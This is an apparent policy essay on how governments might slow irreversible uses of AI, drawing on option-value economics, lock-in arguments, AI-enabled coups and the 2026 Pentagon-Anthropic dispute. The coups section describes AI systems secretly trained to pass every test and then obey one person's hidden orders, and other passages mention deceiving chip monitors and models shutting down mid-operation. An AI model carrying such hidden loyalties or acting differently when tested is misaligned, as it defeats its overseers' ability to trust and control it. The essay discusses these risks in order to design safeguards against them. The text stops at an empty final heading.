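# Decision procedures governments could adopt before irreversible uses of advanced AI

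## What makes a government's use of AI irreversible

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort benefit claims, read satellite images, defend computer networks and help direct weapons. If one of these uses goes badly, officials can usually switch the system off and return to the old way of working. Some uses, however, cannot be reversed, or a government could reverse them only with losses it could not bear. AI policy has only recently begun to consider whether states should bind themselves to special decision procedures before such uses. A decision procedure here means a rule, fixed in advance, that sets who must decide, what steps they must take first, what evidence they need and how long they must wait. States have written few of these rules for AI, but they have long experience with similar ones in war powers, emergency law, weapons review, nuclear policy and environmental law.

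An irreversible use of AI is one whose effects cannot be undone, or can be undone only at a cost or delay that makes the attempt unrealistic. The definition also needs a threshold, because a rule that covered every irreversible loss would cover everything a government does. Time runs in one direction, as Sunstein observed in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), so any loss is in a sense irreversible, even the ten minutes lost to a website outage. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis for environmental policy, defines an irreversible decision as one that commits resources or creates costs that cannot later be recovered, and it allows for many gradations. Clearing a primary forest, for example, destroys it, but a secondary forest may grow in its place and look much the same, with a different ecology.

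Under the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal departments already place each system that makes or supports an administrative decision on a four-level scale. Effects are typically "reversible and brief" at the lowest level and "irreversible and perpetual" at the highest.

### Five causes

The clearest reason a government's use of AI can be irreversible is that models are easy to copy. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numerical parameters produced by training, which are stored as a file. Suppose a government laboratory trains a model to find flaws in software and publishes the weights so that hospitals and power companies can test their own networks. If criminals then become its main users, the laboratory can stop distributing the weights but cannot recall the copies already downloaded. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study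 of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte. He adds that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. Keeping the weights secret offers limited protection, because training spreads copies over many chips and saves more as it proceeds, and a thief may have taken one before anyone was watching. Even if a government deleted every copy, it could not prove to another state that it had done so.

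A government's use of AI can cause irreversible physical harm even if the software is easy to remove. If a state launched a nuclear missile because of an AI system's false warning, officials might be able to disconnect the system within minutes, but they could not recall the missile or bring back the people it killed.

Dependence can make an AI system hard to remove even if each of its effects is mild. An agency might let an AI model decide disability claims and stop hiring caseworkers. It could reverse this at first, but some years later the experienced staff would have retired without training successors, other departments would have built their own procedures around the model's output, and switching it off would leave nobody to decide claims. Barnett expects something similar of whole societies: as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most visible drawbacks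 of restraint grow, and investors commit money on the assumption that progress will continue.

A government can also use AI to make itself hard to remove. A ruling party might replace police officers and soldiers with AI systems loyal to its present leaders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, worked through the extreme version of this. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Institutions have changed course in the past because foreigners intervened, leaders aged and died, new technologies or social changes favoured new values, or insiders rebelled. With AGI, they argue, an institution could weaken each of these pressures:

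- It could store its goals digitally, with error correction and many backups, so that nothing faded in the retelling.
- It could staff every post with AI systems that it had tested in simulated crises.
- Faced with a new kind of question, it could start up a fresh copy of an original system, which had had no time to drift from the founding goals, and ask for a ruling.
- If it also dominated the world economically and militarily, it could watch everyone else cheaply enough to stop a challenger.

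A government could cause lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to change for a very long time, by setting up an institution run by AI systems with fixed goals. "AGI and Lock-in" argues that such an institution could feasibly last millions of years and plausibly trillions, but largely leaves aside how likely this is. The paper grants that nobody yet knows how to give AI systems goals reliably, and its longest horizons assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set the institution up. The same techniques could preserve democratic decision-making or a ban on certain weapons. Even much weaker lock-in would be a problem for an ordinary democracy, because security forces that never refuse an order remove one check on a leader who wants to stay past the end of a term.

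The remaining cause is the response of other states, which the deciding government does not control. If one state automates its missile defence, a neighbour may conclude that its own missiles no longer deter anybody, and build more of them or automate their launch. The first state can later retire its system, but that does not undo the neighbour's response. Restraint can also provoke a response. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand and hide them from inspectors.

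These causes take effect at different speeds. Publishing weights and firing a weapon are irreversible immediately, and officials can know in advance when that moment will come. Dependence and entrenched power build up gradually, and rivals usually take years to respond. Barnett, who grades lost options by how hard they would be to recover, stresses that gradual losses have no visible point of no return. For instance, nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and governments may recognise a threshold only after crossing it.

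Drafters can easily tie a rule to a single event, such as the publication of a model's weights or the signing of a treaty. But to catch a gradual loss of expertise, they have to pick a visible event that stands in for it, such as the closure of a training school or the departure of the last qualified operator, and any choice will be somewhat arbitrary.

### A missile-defence case

A single decision can involve several of these causes. For example, a defence ministry might run missile-defence batteries with human crews, who watch the radar, judge whether an approaching object is hostile and fire interceptors if it is. The ministry has acquired an AI system that does all of this faster, and is considering whether to let the system do the whole job and disband the crews.

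The proposal would both give an AI system the power to fire interceptors and remove the crews who hold that power now. As long as the crews remain, the ministry can take back the power to fire in an afternoon, although it cannot undo a strike on an airliner. Once the crews have gone, it would have to recruit and train new ones, perhaps for years, while a system it no longer trusted defended the country. Neighbouring states will also draw their own conclusions from either step.

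### Option value

Economists measure the difference between a reversible step and an irreversible one by its option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more. The idea goes back to two papers on environmental decisions. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) deals with the development of natural areas, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) deals with a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

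The ministry's choice can be modeled the same way. Suppose there are two periods, and the present arrangement, with human crews, has a value of zero. In each period, the AI system yields a benefit of 10 if it is sound and does damage worth 30 if it is unsound. The ministry puts the probability that it is sound at 0.8, so the expected value of using the system is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period.

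| What the ministry does | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys now and can never go back | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Waits, learns nothing, then deploys | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Waits, learns whether the system is sound, deploys only if it is | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Deploys now, learns from use, ends the deployment if the system is unsound | 2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 10 |

Committing at once is worth 4 to the ministry. Waiting is worth 8 if the ministry finds out in the meantime what it is buying, because it can then avoid the one-in-five chance of a disastrous second period. If it learns nothing, waiting is worth only 2. The best option, worth 10, is to begin now and keep the means of stopping. The ministry should therefore be willing to pay up to 6, the difference between 10 and 4, to keep its crews on for one more period.

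Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument in general form. Write *S* for the second-period benefit with the system and *N* for the benefit without it. Both may be uncertain today, and E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. Then

option value = E[max(*S*, *N*)] − max(E[*S*], E[*N*]).

The first term, here 8, is what the ministry can expect if it chooses after the news arrives. The second, here 2, is what it can expect if it has to choose beforehand. The difference is 6, and it can never be negative, because a decision-maker who has heard the news can always ignore it. An analyst who replaces the uncertain future with its average omits the first term, compares 4 with 2 and recommends immediate deployment. Fisher says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done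 this.

The OECD uses a similar name for a slightly different measure, the value of waiting minus the value of the best immediate commitment, which here is 8 − 4 = 4. The two figures differ by the 2 that the ministry gives up in the first period while it waits. Both are correct, but an official who quotes an option value should say which measure it is.

The results of the example depend on its assumptions. Suppose the waiting period settles the question only with probability *q*. Waiting is then worth 2 + 6*q*, which beats irrevocable deployment only if *q* is above one third. Or suppose the crews have scattered and the ministry must pay an amount *c* to bring them back if it abandons the system. Deploying with that exit is worth 10 − 0.2*c*. At a cost of 10, it is no better than waiting and learning. At 30, it is worth 4, the same as having no exit, because leaving is now no better than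 staying with a bad system. From that point on, the way back is unrealistic, even though it still exists on paper.

Waiting may also do harm, which the example leaves out. The OECD notes that governments may be unable to recover what they spend on cutting emissions, but they also cannot undo the warming that builds up while they wait. For the ministry, the harm would be a missile that the slower human crews fail to stop. If the expected loss from keeping the crews for another period is more than 4, waiting and learning is worth less than even irrevocable deployment.

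How the ministry learns matters as much as whether it learns. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) separates learning by waiting, where evidence accumulates with time, from learning by doing, where evidence comes only from scaling a technology up. Waiting delays the benefits, but learning by doing risks spreading a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) found that when regulators learn about harms from real-world use, the argument generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly if adoption is reversible. The table supports this. If only live operation can reveal a fault, the row worth 8 is no longer available, and a ministry that waits gets 2.

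Real missile attacks are rare, so the ministry might learn very little from a quiet year, whether it operates the defence system live or waits. Simulated attacks and trials alongside the crews look more useful. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a rule for AI products in which the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a confined trial. If it chooses the trial, it uses the results to decide whether to release the product or withdraw it. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour a cap on how far a technology may spread in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The ministry could follow both proposals by handing over one battery before it hands over ten.

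Delay can also help by giving the ministry time to make the technology safer, as Koh and Sanguanmoo add at the end of their analysis. If its engineers used the first period to raise the probability of a sound system from 0.8 to 0.95, waiting would be worth 8 even if nobody learned whether the finished system still had a fault. Without that knowledge, raising the probability to less than 0.85 would not justify the wait, and neither would a delay with no repairs at all.

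Economic models give some grounds for committing later when AI is progressing rapidly. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which concerns firms, faster expected progress can make full deployment today less attractive than waiting or running a pilot, particularly if the firm cannot easily replace parts of what it installs. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the best pace of adoption falls as the technology's growth rate rises, provided that the damage it may do is large and grows with its productivity. Neither model includes an adversary, which a defence ministry would have to consider.

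Some evidence suggests that people reason as the theory recommends. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position now. The evidence on how large option values are in practice is thin and comes from environmental policy. The OECD reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. It also reports a survey of 158 people about a lake in Iowa, in which the price people put on losing the chance to learn was more than three quarters of what they would pay for cleaner water. For a ministry, the calculation is more useful for identifying which questions to ask than for producing a precise figure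 for the option value of its missile crews.

### What a procedure has to settle

Four mechanisms recur in proposals for slowing or structuring such decisions. A deliberation period sets a minimum time between a formal proposal and its execution. A sunset clause ends a law or permission on a set date unless the responsible body renews it. Adversarial review assigns people to examine a proposal and find reasons against it. A reversibility requirement allows a use to begin only if there is a tested way to end it and restore the earlier state.

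Adopting any of these procedures may settle very little, because how well each one works depends on its details. Its drafters have to specify the condition that brings it into force (the trigger), who decides, what evidence they must have, how long the steps take, who may skip a step on grounds such as urgency (the waiver), and what happens if nobody acts (the default).

Canada's directive has some of these parts, although it covers only administrative decisions about the government's clients and would not apply to a missile battery. Its trigger is a score from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Departments complete it at the start of design and again before the system goes into production. Systems that score above 75% go into the top level, where the authority is the Treasury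 Board; the level below needs only the approval of the department's deputy head. The evidence required at the top level includes a review by at least two qualified experts or a peer-reviewed publication of the system's specifications. The default is refusal, since a system that needs approval may not go into production without it.

The scoring gives reversibility too little weight for decisions about irreversible uses. The impact questions, which cover reversibility among other things, together carry 52 of the 169 risk points. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them and the best possible answers elsewhere would score 31% and land in the second-lowest level. A procedure meant for irreversible uses would need to place a system in a higher level for irreversibility alone.

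The missile-defence ministry has to make a choice about each part of the procedure. The trigger could be the transfer of firing authority, which starts the procedure early, or the disbanding of the last crew, by which time the other crews may already have left. The minister might decide alone or need the agreement of the cabinet or parliament. The evidence might come from the manufacturer's tests or from simulated attacks designed by someone else, with civil aircraft among the targets. A one-month wait may suit a budget cycle but be too short for a proper trial. The waiver has to cover cases such as an intelligence report of an attack expected next week, and specify whether the skipped steps must be completed once the danger has passed.

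The default is easy to overlook because it looks like a drafting detail. If parliament has not voted by the deadline, one text could keep the crews in place until it does, while an otherwise identical text could let their contracts lapse and the AI system take over.

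## The case for slowing irreversible decisions

Some researchers who study the long-term effects of AI think governments should slow down the decisions they could not take back. The philosopher William MacAskill gives one of the fullest statements of this view in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025); Forethought is a non-profit that studies how to prepare for very rapid AI progress. Together with the work of others who reach similar conclusions, his argument goes roughly like this:

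1. Advanced AI will force governments to make many momentous decisions within a short time.
2. Some of these decisions will have effects that last for a very long time, perhaps indefinitely.
3. People will understand the choices better later than they do now.
4. Nobody can reliably tell in advance when an option is about to disappear.
5. Governments should therefore put off the irreversible decisions they can put off, and act early to protect options that would otherwise disappear by default.

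*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) forecasts a century's worth of technological progress in about a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if the computing power behind AI stops growing soon. If AI systems also speed up their own improvement, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, progress could be faster still. At ten times the usual pace, a decade's worth of technological progress would occur while a legislature spent a year on a bill.

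To keep options open, MacAskill wants governments to prevent anyone from using AI to set up an autocracy, postpone decisions about who may own resources in space, give major new laws and institutions an expiry date, and slow the intelligence explosion. He says he has not examined these ideas in depth and expects many of them to turn out misguided.

MacAskill's proposal for space shows how governments might slow an irreversible decision. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed the solar system's resources first could outgrow every other country without attacking any of them. States could agree to restrict such claims, with the restriction taking effect only when the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. Until then, they would give up almost nothing. MacAskill thinks a similar clause about travel beyond the solar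 system might meet little resistance today.

Slowing AI progress would be much harder. MacAskill suggests mandatory safety tests for AI systems that do AI research, and international limits on how many chips or power stations countries build each year. But if the United States slows down, China may not. MacAskill hopes both governments would want a slower pace anyway, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten whoever held power. He also hopes each could catch the other cheating in time to respond. Avi Parrack, writing for Forethought in October 2026, argued that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI.

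### How long the effects could last

Delay is worth much more if some mistakes would last for centuries. This argument relies on the claim by Finnveden and colleagues that institutions run by AGI could last for millions of years. They consider their arguments about digital storage and fending off challengers solid, but are less sure that AI systems would take on the intended goals and keep them. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but cannot show that they have ruled out every source of drift. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth and gives up growth and technical progress, because its values would be under little strain if nothing new happened.

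Rulers have wanted this kind of permanence before. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, but after his death Egyptians gradually returned to the old gods and demolished many of his monuments. Even if ageing ended, the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years, according to an analysis by Anders Sandberg that Finnveden and colleagues report. Presumably rivals, rebels or foreign armies remove most dictators before old age does.

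A regime that used AGI to protect itself against all of these would not have to do so at once. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes a gradual process called "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders secure their position for ten years, use that time to make themselves safe for another twenty, and then use those twenty years to prepare for the next forty.

If each step has a 90% chance of success, the regime has about a one in six chance of completing 17 steps, by which point it would have lasted about 1.3 million years. If each step added only ten years, 17 steps would cover 170 years. The argument therefore depends on whether each period of security allows leaders to obtain a longer one. MacAskill's nearest historical case is the United States constitution, whose liberal values have survived in modified form for over 250 years, though Americans have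 amended it many times.

If he is right, the decision that starts the process may look ordinary. A parliament that grants a leader AI-run security forces for ten years might think the step is temporary, even though ten years is long enough for the leader to make that power permanent.

Someone who thinks AGI-run institutions are impossible can still accept much of the case for delay. The missile crews, for example, would be just as hard to replace if nobody ever built AGI. But they should accept less delay, because in their view a mistake would last for years rather than millennia, so the harm done by waiting would more easily outweigh the harm done by the mistake.

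### Losing the ability to restrain AI

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He considers a system in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and inspect one another. He identifies 15 developments that could make such a system unworkable and grades each by how hard it would be to reverse. He defines a catastrophically dangerous model as one that could cause catastrophic harm, help build a model that could, or do either after modification.

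| Barnett's grade | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued progress in algorithms; new methods that need far less computing power, or that make a model more capable by running it for longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing such a model; releasing a model that can operate without people |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as a war between the United States and China |
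| Reversible | Methods of deceiving chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to admit inspectors; lack of credible penalties |

These grades are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements. But he thinks some reversible developments could directly cause irreversible ones, which suggests that governments should not ignore the bottom row. For example, a state that refuses to admit inspectors can admit them a year later, but that will not get rid of a dangerous model it trained in the meantime.

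Progress in algorithms can remove an option without anyone deciding to give it up, and no government can make researchers forget a better method. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today. About 400 chips would be enough after five years at the lower rate, and fewer than 30 after two years at the higher rate. Inspectors who would almost certainly find a data centre with 100,000 chips could easily miss a room with 30.

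Barnett advises governments to act before they have clear evidence of danger, because nobody knows what a model will be able to do before its developers train it. This reasoning could justify almost any precaution, because nobody can show that the point of no return is near if its location is unknown. Barnett partly avoids the problem by recommending measures that he thinks impose little burden and that would allow AI development to continue. Governments could require new chips to report their location, steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning chips, make AI companies report what their models can do, and exchange information with rival states.

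His list also shows that a government would need to review its own most dangerous projects before it trained anything. Because no one can prove deletion, a waiting period between training and use would start too late.

A government's own decision procedure would not help with most of the developments in the table, however, because companies, smugglers and researchers cause them and would continue to do so while a cabinet deliberated. A rule that slowed every government decision on AI would make things worse, because it would delay chip tracking and export controls. Supporters of delay therefore need a rule that slows steps that remove options and exempts steps that protect them. Officials will sometimes disagree about whether a step removes options or protects them. For example, a ban on training large models protects the option of restraint, but a government that closes its laboratories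 may not be able to reassemble their staff.

### Concentrated authority

AI could also make it impossible to take power back from a leader who seizes it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but the plotters needed other people to seize power and to govern afterwards. Soldiers could refuse to fire, officials could resign and workers could strike. A leader who replaced all of them with personally loyal AI systems would no longer need anyone's cooperation, not even that of the allies who helped with the coup.

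The loyalty could be hidden. The head of an AI company might have its systems trained to behave lawfully in every test but carry out his private orders once the army had deployed them. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover, break into military networks or design weapons.

Davidson and colleagues ask governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI before it exists. Under these principles, government AI should follow the law and never serve a political party's interests, and no single person should be able to command enough military AI systems to stage a coup. For instance, orders might have to pass through several human officers, or several senior officials might have to approve them, possibly with a court able to veto them.

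The report also recommends that more than one branch of government oversee the most advanced AI projects. Legislators from all the major parties should know what the systems can do and how officials are using them, and both the legislature and the executive should employ people who can understand this information. The report advises against merging AI development into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government does merge it, courts and legislative committees should oversee the project too.

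Finally, armed forces should buy AI systems from several independent suppliers, so that one supplier with a hidden agenda could not control the whole force. Three manufacturers would not be independent if they all designed their products with the same company's AI, because that AI could insert the same hidden loyalty into all three. The missile-defence ministry could buy from two manufacturers that rely on different AI developers, divide the batteries among several commanders and give a parliamentary committee the test results.

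Independence is hard to arrange in such a concentrated industry. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, NVIDIA accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. But Barnett wants chip production to stay concentrated, since inspectors can watch a few factories more easily than many. A government could pursue both aims by encouraging several companies to develop models using chips from the same few factories, but whoever controlled the factories would then have power over every developer.

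Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, and that officials are likely to examine new systems less carefully in a war or other emergency. They reply that a government cannot change a supplier's contract terms on its own, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. They also think many leaders would seize power if an easy chance came along but would not work to create one. That seems plausible, but it offers little protection against a determined leader.

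Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar discussed a future in which Americans still vote while a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what voters believe. She said that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and that it is not clear they will work at the speed of AI. A procedure triggered only by an attempted coup would not apply in this case.

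These dangers create a problem for the case for delay, because somebody needs enough power to impose it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) objected that MacAskill's earlier work called for a central power that could stop change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power might well lock in its own values. MacAskill has since accepted part of this objection. He warns that if a single country or project gets far enough ahead to slow down safely, it may also become powerful enough to rule everyone else. He would prefer the lead to be shared, whether among several companies in the leading country, within a coalition of democracies or through a fully global project.

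Hanson's objection is much weaker against a procedure that only divides existing authority. If a ministry must obtain parliament's consent before it disbands its missile crews, the minister loses some power and parliament gains only a veto. The objection applies mainly to plans for slowing the whole world down, which would require some institution to stop other people's projects as well as its own.

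### Agreements that cannot wait

Waiting can also close off options that governments would want to keep. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse argues that some agreements benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. Homeowners can insure a house against lightning before a storm, but not after the house has burned down. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 3*, suggested that two leading nations might agree to share the economic gains from AGI instead of racing to build it.

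In Moorhouse's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, each has an even chance of becoming so dominant that it ends up with 10,000 units and leaves the other with 1. Alternatively, they can agree now to take 5,000 units each.

He assumes that each country cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. A country that expects to win with probability *p* then values the gamble as highly as a guaranteed

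10,000^*p* units.

With even chances, the gamble is worth 100 units to each side, while the deal offers each 5,000. Once a country is certain to win, the gamble is worth the full 10,000 to it, so it has no reason to share.

The same formula can help estimate how long the two countries can wait before one of them would reject an even split. A country with a 70% chance of winning values the gamble at about 630 units, so it would still be much better off with 5,000. It would reject an even split only if its chance rose above about 92%. A few months of deliberation would therefore rule out an even split only if one side's chance rose that high in the meantime. That could happen during an intelligence explosion, but it is unlikely in most years. However, the stronger side might demand more than half long before its chance reached 92%.

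The example also depends on the assumption about risk. A government that valued every unit equally would consider the gamble worth 5,000.5 units and narrowly refuse the deal. MacAskill shares Moorhouse's view that most of a very large pie is better than a gamble on all of it, but leaders who care mainly about being ahead of their rival might disagree.

Moorhouse himself is unsure that such a deal would hold. Once one side was confident of winning, sanctions and damage to its reputation would hardly deter it from breaking the deal. A reader of a shorter version, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, similarly replied that stronger parties have often broken the deals they made earlier. The two countries could renegotiate in stages, but whichever was stronger at the next stage would get better terms, so both might race to be stronger. Moorhouse also considers AI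 systems that would retaliate against a breach even when retaliation no longer helped anyone. Installing such a system to enforce a deal would itself be a highly irreversible use of AI.

Supporters of delay can also reply that governments and individuals would be signing away things they did not yet understand. Moorhouse takes this worry seriously and cites Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. He suggests requiring parties to early deals to show that they understand the terms, capping how much anyone can commit, and letting an impartial body cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. With such limits, he would allow a few early deals,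 above all agreements between great powers to share power.

Moorhouse shows that waiting is not always the safe choice, but most of MacAskill's position is consistent with this. MacAskill already wants the United States to consider an early promise to share power and benefits with China. Such an agreement would leave both governments able to make their own choices later, whereas publishing a dangerous model or disbanding the last missile crew would leave everyone with fewer choices. A government can therefore reasonably wait longer before taking steps that reduce everyone's choices than before making an agreement to share power.

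Suppose a neighbouring state offers to keep human crews in charge of its missiles if the defence ministry does the same. Both must sign before either has a working AI system. A compulsory year of study could cause the ministry to miss the agreement. Its procedure could instead let the government sign quickly, with parliament's consent, and require the year of study before the government could withdraw.

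## The case for speed

Extra steps can also make a state less safe. A rival may use the time to gain a lasting lead, and people may die while a system that outperforms human operators waits for approval. Reviewers may not understand what they are reviewing, and anyone who can stop a project may use that power to extract unrelated concessions. Another objection is democratic: elected leaders should not have to follow rules their predecessors wrote. The United States government made several of these arguments in 2026 to justify faster military use of AI.

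The arguments support three separate claims: delay is harmful, it is useless, and it is illegitimate. People often conflate these, but one can be true without the others. A two-week review of the missile-defence system might do almost no harm and achieve nothing. A two-year trial might do a great deal of harm but still prevent a disaster. A supplier that forced the same trial on an unwilling ministry might be right about the danger but lack the authority to decide.

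### The American policy

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, adopted an AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.

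Hegseth told officials to make the newest AI models deployable within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. An official who refuses a request for data from the department's AI office has seven days to justify the refusal. Seven showcase projects, including one that aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", each have a single leader and report progress every month.

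Hegseth expects troops to try AI systems in the field and give feedback within days. He also wants modular designs, so that the department can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. This approach resembles the best option in the missile-defence ministry's table, deploying at once with a way to stop, but it works only if the failures are tolerable. A unit can report a bad supply forecast and get a better one the next week, but feedback can't undo the deaths if an interceptor hits an airliner.

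President Trump set a similar policy for both the armed forces and the intelligence agencies on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI and left agencies dependent on single suppliers while competitors kept deploying their own systems. Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

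The memorandum does keep some safeguards. Agencies must test AI systems and be able to monitor and correct them, commanders remain accountable for how their units use them, and officials have 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. Trump also ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

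The terms for contractors are stricter than those for agencies. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end the contracts and subcontracts of companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy.

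An agency head may keep such a company on if national security requires it, but only under a waiver of at most one year. The agency head must report each waiver in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum sets no limit on renewals.

This waiver lets an agency depart from a policy designed for speed, not skip a safety step. But the White House evidently thinks an expiry date, a written report and a named official can keep exceptions under control. A supporter of slower decisions could ask for the same three conditions before a ministry authorizes an AI system to fire weapons.

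### The dispute with Anthropic

In the January strategy, Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under such a term, a supplier cannot use its contract to forbid any use that the law permits.

According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on the use of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

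In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. In his view, such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but thought today's AI was not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the department to make it more reliable, but said the department had not accepted.

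Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

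After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Both allowed the military up to six months to switch. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

His department's reasons come mainly from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company had become hostile in the press, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and had sought an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. If that is accurate, it is the department's most persuasive example, because a missile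 crew with two minutes to act does not have time to ask a company for permission.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) denied that Anthropic had ever wanted to take part in operational decisions. He wrote that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Before the designation, he had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation Michael mentioned.

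Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. She also found that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She concluded that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them, but accepted that the department could choose any supplier.

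The other law defines a supply chain risk more broadly. On 25 September, a panel of three appeal judges ruled for the government in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the two judges in the majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but reasoned that it still shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version. They said the department would need those versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they also cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

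Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

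### Is delay costly?

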